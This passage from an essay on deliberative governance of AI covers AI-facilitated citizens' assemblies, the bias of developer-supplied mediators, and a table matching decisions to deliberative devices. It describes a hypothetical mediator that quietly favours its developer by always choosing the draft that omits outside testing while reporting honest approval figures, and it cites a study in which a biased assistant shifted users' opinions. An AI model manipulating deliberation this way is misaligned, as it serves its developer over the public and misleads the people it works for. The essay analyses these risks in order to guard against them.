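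Using AI to facilitate deliberation may also change who volunteers. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) told 1,850 people in Germany about deliberation with either AI or human facilitators. People were less willing to join when the facilitator was AI, especially if they thought the technology was risky. An AI-run assembly on AI would therefore tend to attract fewer of the people most worried about AI.

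The most serious objection is that developers would supply the mediator. Google built both of these tools, and Bakker first raised the idea of the AI-drafted constitution in Landemore's plan. A biased assistant can change what people think as well as what they write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about social media, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant shifted towards the side it favoured, both in their essays and in a survey afterwards.

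A mediator could also favour its developer without persuading anybody. Suppose three draft statements would each win 80% approval. One requires outside testing before every release, one requests it "where practicable", and one does not mention it. The mediator could choose the third every time and truthfully report 80% approval.

To prevent this, an independent body could run the mediation on an open model, as Hugging Face did for its investigation, and publish every draft. It could also give the same opinions to models from rival companies and let members choose among the drafts. Rivals may share an interest in weak rules, so members should be able to reject all the drafts and write their own. With those protections, AI seems well suited to interpreting and summarising opinions, with people casting the final vote.

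### Which device fits which decision

The table matches common decisions to the devices that could meet their deadlines and protect their secrets. The deadlines are rough estimates.

| Decision | Time available | Need for secrecy | Device that could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk of mass harm to accept | 4 to 9 months | Low | Citizens' assembly, national or federated |
| What a model should refuse to do | 3 to 6 months | Low | AI-assisted consultation, with a citizens' assembly taking the final vote |
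| Whether one model meets the release standard | 1 to 3 weeks | High | Jury from a trained pool, with certified summaries and opposing experts |
| Whether to stop a training run or test | Minutes to hours | High | Rule agreed in advance, then a manager's order that lapses after 72 hours |
| Whether to tell the victims of an incident | 1 to 2 days | Medium | Rule that requires disclosure unless on-call jurors allow a delay |
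| Whether to lift safety filters for a victim of an attack | Hours to days | High | Manager's decision that lapses after two weeks without jurors' approval |
| Whether to publish a model's weights | No fixed deadline | Medium | Jury with a supermajority rule, and no emergency exception |
| Whether a company handled an incident properly | 1 to 3 months | Medium to high | New jury with the power to call witnesses and demand documents |
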